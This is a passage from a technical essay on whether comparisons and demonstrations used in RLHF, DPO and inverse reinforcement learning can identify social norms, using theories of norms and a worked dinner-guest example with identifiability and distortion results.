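Brandom refused to define norms by the sanctions people actually impose, because a sanction can itself be a mistake. Many social scientists accept that risk because they want to explain why people conform and when they stop. They define norms by things a researcher can observe or ask about, mainly what people expect of one another and how they react to a breach. A learner with all these facts about a community would have a good chance of passing the separation test, but a comparison between two chatbot answers contains only some of them.

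### Bicchieri's conditions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). The definition applies to a rule, a kind of situation and a population. For a single member of that population, its parts are:

- Contingency: she knows that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation.
- Empirical expectations: she believes that enough people follow the rule in such situations.
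- Normative expectations: she believes that enough people expect her to follow it. Some members also need to believe that those people want them to conform and may sanction them.
- Conditional preference: she prefers to follow the rule, provided that she holds both kinds of expectation.

A rule is a social norm if enough members of a group know of it and have a conditional preference for following it. They follow it only when they also hold the expectations on which that preference depends, so a norm can exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri puts no number on "enough" because people have different thresholds.

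A Valley guest knows the rule about refusing first offers, and that it covers dinner with neighbours but not with her sisters. She has seen other guests refuse, and she believes her neighbours think she should too. If she learned that everyone else now said yes at once, or that nobody minded, she would say yes herself. Habits don't depend on expectations in this way. In Bicchieri's example, everyone in Pittsburgh expects others to wear winter coats, but people wear them because of the cold. Bicchieri also distinguishes moral rules from social norms, since a person's reason for not killing doesn't normally depend on whether other people kill.

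Bicchieri counts rules of etiquette as conventions, which people can follow without acting against their own interests. She reserves the term "social norm" for rules that apply where people's interests partly conflict. The Valley's rule fits her definition of a social norm because a hungry guest would gain by breaking it.

Behaviour alone often can't show whether these conditions hold. If nobody in a town stares at strangers, staring may be prohibited, or people may not be interested. Bicchieri also cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay, and they hunted alone so that they wouldn't have to share what they caught. Even a complete record of their days would give an IRL algorithm almost no examples of sharing, although a norm of sharing explained much of what they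 did.

Asking people about their expectations has limits too. Most people follow norms without thinking, and Bicchieri presents her definition as a rational reconstruction, not as a description of their actual reasoning. Until a researcher asks, someone who always tells the truth may not know that she would stop if everyone else lied, so her answer is partly a guess.

### When most people dislike the norm

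The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes personal normative beliefs, which are about what people ought to do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think people ought to do. It reports that often only the expectations affect behaviour. These expectations can be false. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a practice but all go along with it in public, and each mistakes the others' conformity for sincere support.

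Suppose that 80 of 100 Valley adults now find the ritual refusal tedious and wish guests would accept at once. None of them has ever admitted it, and 95 of the 100 believe their neighbours still think a guest ought to refuse. A developer shows all 100 adults two answers, one recommending A (accept at once) and the other B (refuse once, then accept), and fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices.

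| Question on the form | Choose A | Choose B | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which response do you prefer?" | 80 | 20 | A leads by 1.39 |
| "Which response would people here find proper?" | 5 | 95 | B leads by 2.94 |

Each reward model fits its data perfectly, but the two models rank the answers in opposite orders. If the reference policy recommends A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, a chatbot trained on the private preferences recommends accepting at once in 80 percent of its answers, and one trained on the judgments of propriety does so in 5 percent.

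A guest who follows the advice to accept at once will probably be frowned at, even by hosts who also dislike the rule, because a host who thinks everyone else supports it has a reason to appear to support it too. By Bicchieri's definition, refusing once is still the Valley's norm, although four in five people wish it gone. A developer might reasonably side with that majority, but the chatbot would then have learned what people in the Valley like rather than what they hold one another to.

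Researchers have found milder versions of this in real communities. In the early 1970s, an interviewer asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys that Prentice and Miller published in 1993 on drinking at Princeton. In one, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and the average student's on an 11-point scale. They rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. A survey of 242 students found the same pattern. The encyclopedia calls such cases rather common, though neither the landlords nor the students show a reversal as complete as the Valley's.

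A norm in this state is also fragile. If someone published the private answers, guests would learn that few people mind, and their normative expectations would weaken. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct can decay very quickly once people learn how many others break them.

### The theory of appropriateness

Bicchieri explains norms by beliefs and preferences. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, try to do without preference as a basic notion. They suggest that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. On this view, a person uses what she remembers and sees to work out what someone like her does in a situation like this one.

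They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. To test for one, they imagine changing a person's memories. If all her memories of people saying "hello" became memories of people saying "duck duck duck", she would start greeting people that way, and the more of these memories were changed, the more likely she would be to do so. A carpenter's way of cutting a joint is not a convention, because he cuts it that way mainly to make the joint strong. The scope of a convention is the set of people who reproduce it, which may be as small as one family. They call a convention "generic" if it holds among strangers across a whole society.

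Sanctions, meaning utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, also work through memory. A person is sensitive to a negative sanction if remembering it makes her less likely to do what drew it:

$$p\big(a \mid z(o, m')\big) < p\big(a \mid z(o, m)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is what she currently observes, $m$ is her memory, and $z$ is what observation and memory together bring to mind. The altered memory $m'$ differs from $m$ only in that somebody disapproved of an earlier instance of $a$, whoever performed it. For example, a Valley child who overhears her parents laughing about a greedy guest learns from it even though she was not at the dinner.

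Communities differ in how they express disapproval, so a learner has to know what counts as a sanction. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to make their disapproval plainer each time.

With these terms they define normative behaviour for a choice between two options. Picking $a$ over $a'$ in context $c$ is normative when at least one convention of generic scope encourages picking $a$ over $a'$ or discourages picking $a'$ over $a$. In the Valley, refusing once is normative because people who have never met agree in calling an immediate yes greedy, and they do so because others always have. Like a pairwise comparison in RLHF, this definition has a context and two options. But it ranks the options by how strangers across a society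 habitually react, whereas RLHF ranks them by what one rater chose.

An implicit norm, as Leibo and colleagues use the term, is much like a practice-embedded norm. Members largely agree about which acts break it but have no standard wording for it. The main example is how close to stand or sit during a conversation. A 1982 study found that Japanese people sat farther apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between. Few people could name the right distance, and those who tried would give different answers. Tipping works similarly in many places. Raters will seldom see breaches of such norms because they mostly compare written answers, which rarely describe a distance, a pause or a tone of voice.

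Comparisons also provide information that ordinary talk often omits, because people usually mention only the best option ("we do it this way here") and seldom give a full ranking. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who belongs to four social groups. Two of them rank three actions $a_1, a_2, a_3$, and the other two rank them $a_3, a_2, a_1$. If she hears only each group's favourite, she never hears of $a_2$, the obvious compromise, and learns to choose one of the extremes. Similarly, a newcomer to the Valley will often hear that guests should refuse once, but may never hear that refusing throughout is better than accepting at once. A rater who compares A with C supplies that information directly.

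The team's sequel, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), treats a sanction as information that changes what a person thinks is appropriate, not as a quantity of reward. Leibo and colleagues had already conceded that one could restate their theory in terms of reward, and they argue only that their own version is simpler. Their theory therefore doesn't show that a reward model, which reduces every judgment to a number, is unable to represent a norm.

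These theories offer definitions and conjectures, but no tests of whether a learner can recover norms from expectations and sanctions. One conjecture is that newcomers will adopt a population's norms after observing its sanctions. This assumes that newcomers can recognise a sanction and already complete patterns much as the locals do.

Researchers disagree about whether a norm needs anything beyond enforcement, and the lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* contrast two views. H. L. A. Hart and, more recently, Brennan and colleagues hold that members must accept the rule as a common standard. Westra and Andrews (2022) require only that a community maintain a pattern of conformity, and Heyes (2024) argues that reinforcement learning can produce both compliance and enforcement without that acceptance. If Westra, Andrews and Heyes are right, a learner could infer norms from records of who did what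 and who objected. Bicchieri's conditions also require evidence of beliefs, and she allows for norms that nobody enforces.

### Norms as equilibria of group enforcement

In a 2012 model by the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group has no police and relies on its members to punish breaches voluntarily. One person's disapproval seldom deters anyone, so bystanders have to join in, and each has reason to do so only if she expects the others to. A Valley aunt, for example, scolds a greedy guest partly because she expects the other diners to back her. A norm in this model is an equilibrium, where each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's.

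To act together, members of a group need a shared way of classifying conduct as acceptable or not. In modern states, courts and legislatures do much of this classifying. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) also includes informal institutions, such as talk around a fire or a discussion among colleagues about someone who left the milk out. Hadfield argues that RLHF rests on the false assumption that judgments exist in people's heads, ready for a developer to extract. In her view, the group's shared system shapes those judgments, and they change with it. Someone learning a group's norms should therefore watch what people punish and which authorities they consult when predicting what others will punish. She criticizes many models of norms for looking only at who complies.

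Hadfield's approach also helps explain why so many norms seem arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. They don't mean that the people who follow silly rules find them silly. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá of Brazil, whose men smoke every part of an arrow, including the feathers, keep their arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An IRL system that looked for whatever makes an arrow fly well would probably drop most of these practices. But the one man who makes long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

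To find out what a group might gain from such rules, they built a simulation. Each interaction involves two group members and an outsider who may break a rule. At random, one member becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish a breach when they are bystanders and lose a small amount in every interaction to signal this. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks it. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, and they can leave for good at any time with a payoff of zero. Ignoring the loss from signaling, members gain on average by staying only if more than half of the group are punishers.

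Silly rules let members learn about each other without risk. Interactions involving these rules add to the important ones, so in a group where nine rules in ten are silly, members go through ten interactions for every one in a group with no silly rules. How much each observation changes a member's estimate depends on how sure the member already is, which is represented by imaginary starting counts of punishers and non-punishers. Counts of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 60 percent punishers, which falls only to 59 percent after the member meets one non-punisher. Counts of 1.2 and 0.8 also give 60 percent, but one non-punisher cuts the estimate to 40 percent.

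The researchers ran each setting on 1,000 groups of 100 members.

| Scenario | Actual share of punishers | Starting counts | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often, because signalling costs add up |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups hold together better |
| Real decline | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner, which is better for members |

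When the doubt was unfounded, about 75 percent of groups where nine in ten rules were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

This result depends on the assumption that each member enforces either every rule or none. If people who are strict about table manners often overlook broken promises, their conduct at dinner is little evidence of whether they would defend someone who had been cheated. The simulation gives a possible reason why arbitrary rules last, but because its members know all the rules from the start, it provides no evidence about how a newcomer could learn them.

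Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of two mistakes an AI system could make if it ignored the distinction. It might expect dress codes to be as uniform across the world as rules against dangerous driving, even though silly rules can vary arbitrarily. It might also treat every rule it saw people enforce as equally important, and then break an important rule when it couldn't obey them all. The Valley's rule about second helpings is silly in this sense, so nobody could infer it from general knowledge of what is good for people.

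### What a comparison leaves out

The table sets what a comparison records against the evidence that each account calls for.

| Account | What a learner needs to know | What a comparison supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Bicchieri | What members think others do and expect, and whether they would still conform if they thought otherwise | One rater's choice, which may express a liking or an expectation |
| Leibo and colleagues | Who approved or disapproved of what, in which setting, and whether strangers react alike | A choice in whatever setting the prompt describes |
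| Hadfield and Weingast | Which acts bystanders punish, whom they consult and whether others will join in | A verdict from someone who need not punish anybody |

Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by recording which community a rater belongs to and asking how many of her neighbours would object to each response. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar design for groups of language-model agents. The researchers privately ask each agent what it expects others to do and what it thinks others expect. They then test whether the gap between these expectations and the agent's own contribution predicts how it changes its contribution in the next round. Researchers could ask people the same questions.

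Data on sanctions are harder to collect because a strong norm produces few of them. In the simulation, the outsider never breaks a rule in front of a punisher, so an observer would see no effective punishment. In the Valley, too, the aunt's nudge is common only while children are learning. Asking raters helps here because a developer can show them breaches that adults almost never commit. If the developer pairs an answer that breaks a silly rule with one that breaks an important rule, the raters' choices can also show which rule matters more.

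*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the training signal in both RLHF and DPO is fixed when the developer collects the data and doesn't update itself after release. If a norm is an equilibrium, it can shift when expectations shift, and preference comparisons collected earlier would then describe a norm that people no longer enforce.

### Expectations within raters' choices

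One reply is that raters already know what people expect and judge accordingly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who think RLHF is best understood as fitting models to the normative standards of a particular context rather than to a user's preferences.

There is some indirect evidence that raters' choices reflect a sense of what is proper. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares how well language models predict people's behaviour before and after training on human preferences. Training improved predictions for one-shot games, where people's behaviour tends to match normative theory, but worsened them for games with many rounds, where it departs from the theory. The paper attributes this to raters rewarding cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. Even if that explanation is right, fairness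 in a game is a very general standard, and these results don't show that raters convey the manners of any particular community.

The reply is most plausible when raters belong to the community being studied, can tell what setting the prompt describes, and have a task that makes them imagine other people's reactions. A rater comparing two pieces of advice for a dinner guest will think about the host, but if she is comparing two jokes, she may pick the one she finds funnier.

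It is less plausible that preference learning can recover norms that people obey only when others are watching. Bicchieri notes that some people conform only because someone might sanction them, and a Valley rater alone at a screen needn't worry that her neighbours will. She may worry instead about the developer, who screened her, wrote her instructions and can stop sending her work. Her choices would then reflect what the developer expects.

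The divided Valley shows how much depends on the way raters read a vague question such as "Which response is better?" Let $q$ be the share of raters who take it to mean "which would people here find proper?", while the rest give their private preference, and suppose that how they read the question has nothing to do with what they privately like. The share who choose B is then

$$0.95q + 0.20(1-q) = 0.20 + 0.75q$$

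B wins a majority only if $q$ is above 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, the reward model would score A and B equally, although 95 percent of the raters believe that their neighbours expect a guest to refuse.

The developer can't work out $q$ from the comparisons. If 65 percent of raters choose B, they may come from this Valley, with $q$ at 60 percent, or from a place where 65 percent of people happen to like refusing once and nobody cares what a guest does. The developer could tell the two places apart by asking the same raters both of the more precise questions.

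## What comparisons and demonstrations can determine mathematically

In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of them would determine its value. If a developer can't tell how raters read a question, for example, collecting a million more answers to it won't help. Demonstrations and comparisons each leave parts of a reward unidentified, and how much they leave open depends on what the developer assumes about the people who supplied them.

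### Why the guest takes off his shoes

A guest who takes off his shoes at the door on nearly every visit may like walking in his socks, fear that the host will reproach him, or think that guests in this community ought to take their shoes off. An IRL algorithm has to choose among these explanations using only a record of his visits.

Suppose his choices follow the logistic curve, so that only the difference in reward between his two options matters. Three rewards then fit the record equally well:

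- Liking: walking in socks is worth 2 to him, and keeping his shoes on is worth 0.
- Fear: taking his shoes off costs him 1 in effort. Keeping them on costs him 6 if the host notices, which happens half the time, so it costs 3 on average.
- Norm: taking them off costs 1 in effort, and keeping them on costs 3 whether or not anybody notices.

In each case, taking them off scores two points higher, so he takes them off on 88 percent of ordinary visits. The predictions differ only when circumstances change.

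| Reward | Ordinary visit | He knows the host is out | The host says shoes are fine today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Fear | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| Norm | 88% | 88% | 27% |

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in one of the earliest papers on IRL. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because a person with nothing to gain or lose has no reason to act differently. Their algorithm selected the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but the guest's actual reward may be a different one that also fits the behaviour.

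Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards fit the same demonstrations. They assume a finite set of situations, unlimited data and a known rule by which the person turns rewards into actions. If the person chooses noisily, as this guest does, two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour exactly as it was. One is potential shaping:

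$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the resulting situation, and $\gamma$ the weight the person gives to the next step compared with this one. $\Phi$ assigns each situation a number, which is zero once the episode is over. Setting $\Phi$ to 3 at the door turns the liking into the norm by taking three points from both options, so socks fall from 2 to −1 and shoes from 0 to −3.

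The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average constant. This can turn a norm against keeping shoes on into a fear of being noticed. If the host notices half the time, a guest's penalty of 3 for keeping his shoes on becomes 6 when she notices and 0 when she doesn't. Demonstrations also don't determine the reward for anything that never happens in them, such as the host giving permission.

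Moving reward between outcomes causes problems when the learned reward is used in a new setting. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the outcomes change, for instance because the host goes out, then for any scoring of the affected actions, some reward produces that scoring and still fits all the earlier visits. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. An engineer could forbid such rewards, but that would rule out the fear explanation by assumption.

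Watching the guest in more varied conditions would help, as the table suggests. The last column is for Bicchieri's question of whether he would still conform if he thought nobody expected him to. But the record of each visit would have to include whether he believed anyone would notice and whether the host had excused him, and a camera in the hall would record these only if somebody mentioned them.

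### When the guest may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the algorithm is given the rule by which the guest turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which converts the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner converts that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

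Three odd explanations therefore fit the guest's behavior perfectly. He may have no goals and take off his shoes automatically. He may be perfectly rational and want exactly what he does. Or he may want the opposite of what he does and be perfectly irrational, so he always fails to get it. Watching him in more houses can't rule out any of these, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do everywhere.

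Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair is correct when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three odd pairs contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible account of the guest also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, with both the reward and the planner reversed, so program length can't be used to distinguish what he wants from what he wants to avoid.

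These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could express the true account in a very short program. The claim that sensible accounts are longer than the odd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the complexity of human biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

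Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. But the paper also cites research that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. An engineer from the Coast who watched a hungry Valley guest refuse food might build in a bias that makes people turn down what they want. The aunt would say that he has manners, which also predicts the refusal but attributes it to a norm instead of a bias.

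The theorem still applies if we ask the guest, because his answer is more behaviour, and treating it as sincere is another normative assumption. That assumption seems reasonable in most conversations. The theorem shows that developers need such assumptions but doesn't rule out good ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing IRL methods can do well on well-specified problems.

### Comparisons by one person

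Comparisons can determine more than demonstrations. An interviewer could ask the guest whether he would rather keep his shoes on unnoticed or keep them on and have the host notice. If he cares only about reproach, he will strongly prefer to go unnoticed, whereas the norm reward above is the same in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons identify the reward of everything that can happen, under two conditions. The person must compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps and nothing happening at all, and the probability of each choice must follow a logistic curve based on the difference in reward. The proof relies partly on the person making mistakes, because their frequency shows how large that difference is. If someone chooses B over A 88 percent of the time, B's reward is two points higher, but if they always choose B, we learn only that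 its reward is higher.

That theorem assumes that all the answers reflect a single reward and that errors follow the formula exactly. RLHF usually pools comparisons from many raters, whose rewards may differ.

### What happens when two communities are pooled

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood, or reading of the instructions. Their main theorem is that a reward model that ignores hidden context ranks responses by Borda count if the developer shows all pairs of responses equally often and collects unlimited data. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

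Suppose raters compare three responses to the host's offer: A (accept at once), B (refuse once, then accept) and C (keep refusing). Sixty percent of the raters come from the Coast and rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 percent come from the Valley and rank them B, C, A. Raters always choose the response they rank higher. The table shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column.

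| | against A | against B | against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B comes first, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. To see why, write $p_{ij}$ for the share of raters who choose response $i$ over response $j$, and $s_i$ for the score of $i$. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which for each response means

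$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

The model's predicted total of wins for each response must therefore equal the actual total, and a response with a larger total must have a higher score. Solving the equations with A's score set to 0 gives B a score of 0.31 and C −1.24. These scores reproduce all the totals, but the model's prediction for every pair is wrong.

| Pair | Share in the data | Model's prediction |
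|---|---|---|
| B over A | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained chatbot recommends B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent, to everyone and wherever the dinner is. B, the Valley's favourite, comes first because nobody ranks it last, while the Valley ranks A, the Coast's favourite, last. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the known defects of Borda-like rules. A voting rule that always chooses Condorcet winners would have chosen A, but neither A nor B is the norm of both communities.

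Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences in a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. If slightly more than a third of the Coast raters pretended to rank C above B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would come first.

Pooling does less harm when hidden context affects every response in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility (how much people value a response on average) if deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Errors by tired or careless raters may come close to meeting this requirement. Differences in norms don't, because they concentrate on particular responses. In the guest example, raters disagree only about A, and all of them rank B above C.

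### How the choice of pairs changes the result

The Borda result also depends on which pairs the developer shows. If raters see only A with B and A with C, A wins 60 percent of the time in both comparisons and comes first. B and C get equal scores, although every rater prefers B to C. More generally, A comes first whenever the developer shows B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. The ranking changes even though the raters' preferences don't, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct it. This matters in practice because candidate responses in real datasets often cover a narrow range.

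Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in DPO. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of the first two.

They also tested the idea on a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers, from very likely to not at all likely, as competing responses, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was each group's second or third choice. A modest change in the sampling changed the winner. The survey respondents weren't comparing chatbot answers, so the example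 shows only that real divisions of opinion can be large enough to cause the problem.

### One answer per rater

If each rater gives one anonymous answer, a developer can't tell from the data whether the raters belong to two communities with firm, opposed views or one community with no settled view. Suppose 60 percent of raters belong to a community that always ranks three options A, B, C, and 40 percent belong to one that always ranks them B, C, A. Then 60 percent of raters will choose A over B. The same would happen in a single community whose members draw a ranking at random each time they are asked, with a 60 percent chance of A, B, C and a 40 percent chance of B, C, A. The probability of every answer to every pair is the same in both cases, and so is the fitted reward model.

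Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add another possibility. Some raters may have no preference, or think that neither answer is acceptable, and choose only because the form forces them to. For each pair they define three quantities. The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the share choosing one response minus the share choosing the other, here 0.2. The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, between kinds of rater, of their average answer, with A counted as +1, B as −1 and "neither" as 0. If the undecided choose by a fair coin toss, single anonymous answers identify $\mu$, and the other two can take any values that satisfy

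$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

The table works out three populations that produce the same 60:40 split.

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, contradicts herself | Would answer "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% Coast and 40% Valley, all firm | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| One community choosing at random | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% firmly for A, 80% with no view | 48% | 40% | 80% |

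Asking the same people the same question again separates the first two rows. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which raters contradict themselves, equals $\tau/2$. Letting raters abstain reveals $\alpha$. Both quantities help determine whether a developer should average out the noise, give different users different answers, or ask a better question. In their simulations, a procedure given only single answers chose among these options about as well as chance.

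Saravanan and colleagues' formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. A rater who remembers her first answer and wants to look consistent will seem to have a firmer view than she does. Repeating the question also can't show whether a firm view is a personal preference or a judgment of what is proper. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects a difference in values.

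Asking each rater more than one question also helps distinguish the two populations. In the firm population, each rater either chooses A over both B and C or rejects A both times. In the random population, a rater's two answers match only 52 percent of the time.

Community labels reveal the two norms more directly. If the developer records where each rater comes from, they can see that raters from the Coast always favour A and raters from the Valley always favour B. However, the labels have to distinguish between communities whose norms differ. If the Valley and the Coast are in the same country, labelling raters only by country doesn't separate their answers.

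If the user writes in the prompt that the dinner is in the Valley, the reward model can score the same answer differently for different places. This works only if raters judge by the standards of the place named. If Coast raters apply their own manners to a Valley dinner, their origin is still hidden context, and the reward model will learn a mixture of Coast and Valley raters' views about the Valley.

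### How far pooled comparisons can miss the average

Some developers might be content with a single policy that satisfies people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether comparisons are enough to find even such a policy. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. A constant $\kappa$, the same for all users, sets how reliably they choose the response they value more. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the penalty on drifting from the reference policy.) Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns.

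If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when the list of responses is long, however many users take part. An example with $\kappa = 5$ shows where the loss comes from. About 20 percent of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at nothing. The other 80 percent value the special response at nothing and every other response at 0.1. With these proportions each pair splits 50:50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data look the same whichever response is the special one, so a method can only guess. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, and its choices can't show it, because a person who chooses her favourite 99 percent of the time has almost no room to choose it more often.

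In some cases, ordinary RLHF has higher distortion than this lower bound. Gölz and colleagues also prove an upper bound on RLHF's distortion when no constraint keeps the policy near its reference, and this upper bound is the square of the lower bound.

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response valued at 1 over one valued at 0 | Floor for any method | Ceiling for RLHF without a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
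| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When drift from the reference policy is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the responses the policy can use. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

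Nash learning from human feedback reaches the floor in all the settings studied. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than fitting scores. In the guest example, it would always recommend A if there were no limit on drift.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a possibly weighted average is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. They confirm that anonymous data can't identify this average. Pairing each comparison with another by the same rater allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every group answers every pair, they can construct a loss that finds the best single policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can find this policy and also use the pairs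 on which groups disagree.

Another possible remedy is to measure how long raters take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a rater as someone who gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. Choices and response times together identify the population's average preference, even when raters are anonymous. The result assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which may not hold between communities or within them.

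All of these results take average utility as the goal, and that goal is doubtful for norms. If a method learned the exact average over the Valley and the Coast, the top-scoring response would be the one that displeases people least across both places, but a guest needs to know what is proper in one of them. A norm also doesn't become weaker because another community doesn't care about it.

### Learning a policy for each group

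Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy depend on who is asking. The developer lists groups in advance, and they may overlap, so a user who grew up in the Valley and now lives on the Coast can belong to both. The paper's algorithm uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that reaches the distortion floor of Gölz and colleagues in every listed group. Its error for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users sampled from that group. To achieve the same error for a group that makes up 1 percent of users, the total sample must therefore be about a hundred times as large as for the whole population.

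The guarantee improves when a group's members want the same thing. If nearly all of them share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time, the distortion approaches 1, meaning almost nothing is lost. The Valley and the Coast fit this case because each has one answer everyone there prefers. Labels unrelated to people's preferences leave the worst case unchanged.

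Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. The ratings reflect personal taste rather than norms, but the mathematics is the same for both. To use the algorithm in a chatbot, the developer needs to know which groups each user belongs to when the chatbot answers.

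### Distributions, mixtures and personal models

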